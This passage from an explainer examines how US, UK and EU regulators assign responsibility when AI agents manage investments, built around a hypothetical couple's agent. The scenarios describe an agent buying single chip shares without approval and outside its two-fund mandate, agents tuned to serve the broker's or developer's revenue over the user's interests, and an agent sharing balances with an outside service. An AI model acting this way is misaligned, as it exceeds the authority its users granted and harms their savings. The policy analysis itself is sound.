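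The members also want the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal that it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise, not just disclose, certain conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors. It would clearly have applied to a hosted agent that traded more often because trading earned the broker money.

### An agent sold by a technology company

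In this arrangement, the company sells the couple an investing agent, perhaps for $20 a month, and promises that the agent will manage their savings toward a goal. This goes beyond supplying a general model that the couple connect to their broker.

An agent that picks a portfolio for one couple's house deposit looks much more like an investment adviser than a general chatbot that answers an occasional question about funds. The legal definition covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It excludes publishers, but in 1985 the Supreme Court tied that exclusion to impersonal advice for a general readership. The agent's advice is personal, so it would be hard to fit within the exclusion. The chatbot's provider has a better argument that it isn't in the business of giving investment advice.

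If the company counts as an adviser, it owes the couple a fiduciary duty even if it never registered. But the Husch Blackwell lawyers point out that the adviser could be any of several parties, including the developer, the platform that deploys the agent and a firm that licenses it to users. They think the SEC may settle the question case by case through enforcement. That could take years, and the couple would have to either wait or sue before it is settled.

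Outside regulated advice, nobody has to give the couple a standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that developers may steer agents to put the developers' interests ahead of users'. It proposes a duty of loyalty for agents in areas such as finance. Registered advisers already have this duty, so the proposal would mainly affect companies that are not, or claim not to be, advisers.

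AI companies are using contracts to limit their responsibility. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. A start-up that builds an investing agent on a model sold under such terms could owe duties to the couple and have no one to pass the cost of a mistake to. If the start-up goes bankrupt, the couple's claim may be worth little.

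The same article describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October. Under the act, builders and business users of agents could face civil and criminal liability if their agents hack something. It would not apply to the chip trade, because the couple gave the agent access to their account.

### An agent run by a registered adviser

An adviser that uses an agent has the same duties as one that uses a spreadsheet. It can't defend the chip trade by saying that a model chose the shares. The couple need their money in five years, can accept only a limited loss and already depend on the chip industry for their pay. An adviser that knew this and still put $6,000 into one chip maker would struggle to show that the purchase suited them. If it never asked about their circumstances, it would have neglected its duty to learn about the client.

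Even then, the couple would not automatically get their $2,400 back. The Advisers Act gives clients no general right to sue for damages. The SEC can act against the firm, while the couple would usually rely on state law or on arbitration, a private procedure that many client contracts require.

A breach may also be much harder to notice than a forbidden purchase. In 2022 the SEC brought a case against three Charles Schwab subsidiaries over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that advertised no advisory fee. Its portfolios held 6% to 29.4% of their assets in cash. Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined the amount and that the service sought the best returns. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk.

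Schwab's affiliated bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that the disclosures between March 2015 and November 2018 were misleading. The Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

The couple's account shows how small such a cost can look. Suppose bonds earn 2.5%, clients receive 0.1% on cash, and the bank lends at 3%. With a $20,000 account, the yearly amounts would be:

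| Share in cash | Cash held | What the couple give up | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1,200 | $29 | $35 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $48 | $58 |
| 29.4% | $5,880 | $141 | $171 |

When 10% of the couple's account is in cash, the service costs them 0.24% of the account each year, although the stated fee is zero. Their statements would show no charge, no unusual order and no breach of a loss limit. Cash makes the account safer, so the allocation would pass a test that checks only for excessive risk. The agent in the monitoring example could follow such an allocation perfectly and pass nearly every check.

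Kurz and colleagues describe the same problem in their model, where a hidden weight on the manager's revenue changes which portfolio is chosen. The Schwab case shows that existing law can apply to a conflict of interest inside an automated allocation, but the penalty came more than three years after the period in question ended. The couple can protect themselves better by asking any adviser why the portfolio holds what it holds, and what the firm or its affiliates earn from each part.

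### What American regulators have said since

The members of Congress asked the SEC to answer thirteen questions by 31 July. No published reply is known. According to *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, all the signers are Democrats, who are in the minority in the House and can't compel an answer on their own.

Jarvis (2026) reports that the director of the SEC's investment management division, speaking about AI more generally, told advisers in October not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", because guidance might be "too limited and too late". This was a warning to act on their existing duties, but it did not settle who counts as an adviser. Corso (2026) reports that the SEC will scrutinise financial firms' use of AI to make sure they are protected against cyberattacks.

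FINRA has been more specific about agents. Its 2026 oversight report lists risks that Ruppert repeats in his account of how brokers are starting to use them. The couple's account could show all seven:

| FINRA's risk | A possible example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent buys the chip shares without approval |
| Scope and authority | The mandate forbids single companies |
| Auditability | Nobody can trace which article led to the order |
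| Data sensitivity | The agent passes the couple's balances to an outside service |
| Domain knowledge | A general model overlooks that the couple's pay depends on chips |
| Rewards | The developer tuned the agent for high returns and ignored large losses |
| General risks of generative AI | The figure that prompted the purchase was invented |

The list neither creates new requirements nor reinterprets existing ones. Ruppert presents the observations as help for firms and repeats that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. The list covers brokers' own use of agents and leaves open whether a broker must supervise an agent that a customer brings along.

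FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, took the same position on 15 October, saying in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He wants people at each firm to be accountable for the models and their results, and expects this accountability to become more important as agents gain autonomy.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give users a right to delegate online tasks to an agent of their choice. He released a draft for comment on 29 June and later introduced it as S. 5051. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as introduced, and there is no known vote on it. The bill has no legal force unless it becomes law.

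The draft's central term is "custodial user agent". Under the definition quoted in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026), the user must expressly authorise the software to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says platforms would have to give such agents access. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and certify that they meet duties that no contract can waive.

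The documentation requirement could help the couple by giving them a record that the agent's authority covered two funds and excluded single companies. But someone investigating the chip trade would also need a record of the agent's decision.

It is less clear whether the bill would require an agent to choose suitable investments. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Goodman reads this broadly, as a ban on "double agents" that work for a platform at the user's expense. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the duties as covering data use, privacy and cybersecurity. On that narrower reading, an agent that protected the couple's data could invest their house deposit in a chip maker without breaching those duties.

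Robinhood, which has about 29 million customers, may also fall outside the bill. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, the draft covers personal finance platforms only if they had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. Unless the introduced text sets a different threshold, the bill would cover large banks that block outside agents but not, at its current size, Robinhood, the broker that has done most to invite them in. Warner has separately urged the US Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services.

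### Britain: what the agent does

Four British regulators, for competition, finance, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they published a joint statement on personal AI agents. The summary of the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says they intend to apply existing legal frameworks. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the regulators welcome the agents but warn of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They want businesses to work out how users give permission, how to disclose commercial interests behind a recommendation, who is responsible for errors and how users can have those errors put right.

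The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, because the requirement depends on what its agent does. Under the general law, giving financial advice can require authorisation, and so can managing someone else's investments with discretion. The FCA already treats copy trading, in which a customer's account automatically repeats another trader's orders, as investment management if the customer does nothing for each trade. An investing agent that acts without approval is much like that service, although it follows the customer's own instructions.

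An update to an agent can change who is responsible for its trades. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that starts by explaining a household's spending and later recommends loans. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF regulators said they expected companies to check such changes against the rules. An investing agent's move from showing a portfolio to trading it deserves the same check.

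An authorised firm is responsible for its systems even if it bought them from someone else. The Consumer Duty requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks, and that the FCA can fine firms or ban individuals. If the couple lived in Britain and an authorised firm's agent made the chip trade, they could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without paying for a lawyer.

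Investors who connect an agent themselves could probably complain only about the broker, and only for the broker's own mistakes. The FCA does expect regulated firms to prepare for customers' agents by establishing when they are dealing with one, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A broker that recorded "two funds only" and then accepted an order outside that limit would be in a weaker position than one that knew nothing about the mandate. That could discourage brokers from asking about mandates unless the FCA requires it.

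According to The Paypers, the FCA found that only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse after acting on advice from general AI tools. The FCA wants AI companies to add clear disclaimers. A disclaimer may stop the couple from relying on an unregulated tool, but it won't help them recover their losses if they do.

### The European Union: suitability

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, defines portfolio management as managing a client's investments with discretion under a mandate. A firm that does this must assess whether each decision is suitable, meaning that it fits the client's objectives and risk tolerance, that the client can bear the possible loss, and that the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the firm lacks the information to assess this, it must not go ahead.

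The chip trade would fail at least the first of these tests, because the couple wanted broad funds and a limited loss. A 2017 regulation under MiFID II keeps the firm responsible for the suitability assessment, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility.

The same regulation requires a firm whose client is two or more people to have a written policy on whose information it collects and how it assesses them together. If the group can't agree, ESMA's guidelines advise basing the assessment on the weakest financial situation or the most conservative objectives among them. Under that approach, the couple's account would hold 26% in shares, the cautious partner's choice, instead of the 35% they settled on. They can still choose 35% if they agree on it and can bear the loss.

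In a May 2024 statement on AI, ESMA said that firms' management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA expects firms to test and monitor their systems, keep records of how they use AI, and be open with clients about it. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots for work, with or without their managers' knowledge. It explains how MiFID II applies and doesn't create separate rules for agents.

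As in the United States, these duties apply only when a firm provides the service. If a customer's own agent sends an order for an ordinary share or fund, the broker may be able to treat the order as placed on the customer's initiative and skip the assessment. For options and other complex products, the broker has to check whether the customer understands them, but not whether they suit the customer's goal.

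A hosted agent is harder to classify. When a service automatically turns other people's trading signals into orders and the client takes no action on each trade, ESMA treats it as portfolio management. If regulators extended this treatment to hosted agents, a European broker couldn't rely on the argument that the agent is like a friend. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the question, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not portfolio management.

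The Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises governments and regulators, also published final guidance for financial firms in October. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the board recommends that firms define when an agent needs human approval, based on the risk of each use. The board dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", stressing that agents reason differently from people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The guidance isn't binding, and it isn't addressed to people who connect their own agents.

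### Whether new rules are needed

The case for relying on existing rules is strongest where a regulated firm makes the decision. The Schwab settlement rested on a law from 1940, which was enough to hold the firm responsible for a portfolio built by software. General duties also still apply when technology changes, while a rule written for agents that connect through MCP might be out of date before it took effect.

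Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) mostly takes this view, though its officials have differed. In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, thought the regulator would need more authority over AI. According to Legal 500, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee three months later that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. He added that the boundary of regulated advice might eventually have to move. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA's October guidance proposed no new rules.

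That boundary is the main weakness of the existing rules. The rules protect the couple well if an adviser runs the agent, but barely at all if the couple connect the same model themselves. The hosted agent falls between these cases, but it may not need a new law. The SEC could explain when an agent's choice counts as a broker's recommendation and when trading without approval counts as discretion. Its lack of guidance is a larger problem than any gap in its powers, because customers are already opening accounts assuming that one answer is right.

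Responsibility is harder to assign when users connect their own agents. Making the broker repay losses from every trade that breaks a mandate would protect the couple, but everyone would pay for it. If 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts lost $2,400 to a breach each year, repaying them would cost $3.6 million, or $24 per account, which is twice what the couple pay each year for a model at $1 a month. A broker also can't enforce instructions it has never seen, and customers could take greater risks if they expected it to cover their losses.

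A narrower rule would let customers record a few limits with the broker, such as permitted assets and a maximum order size, and make the broker liable if it accepts an order that breaks them. The couple would recover the $2,400, because the broker could have refused the chip order with a simple check. If the agent bought the wrong one of their two permitted funds, they would still bear the loss.
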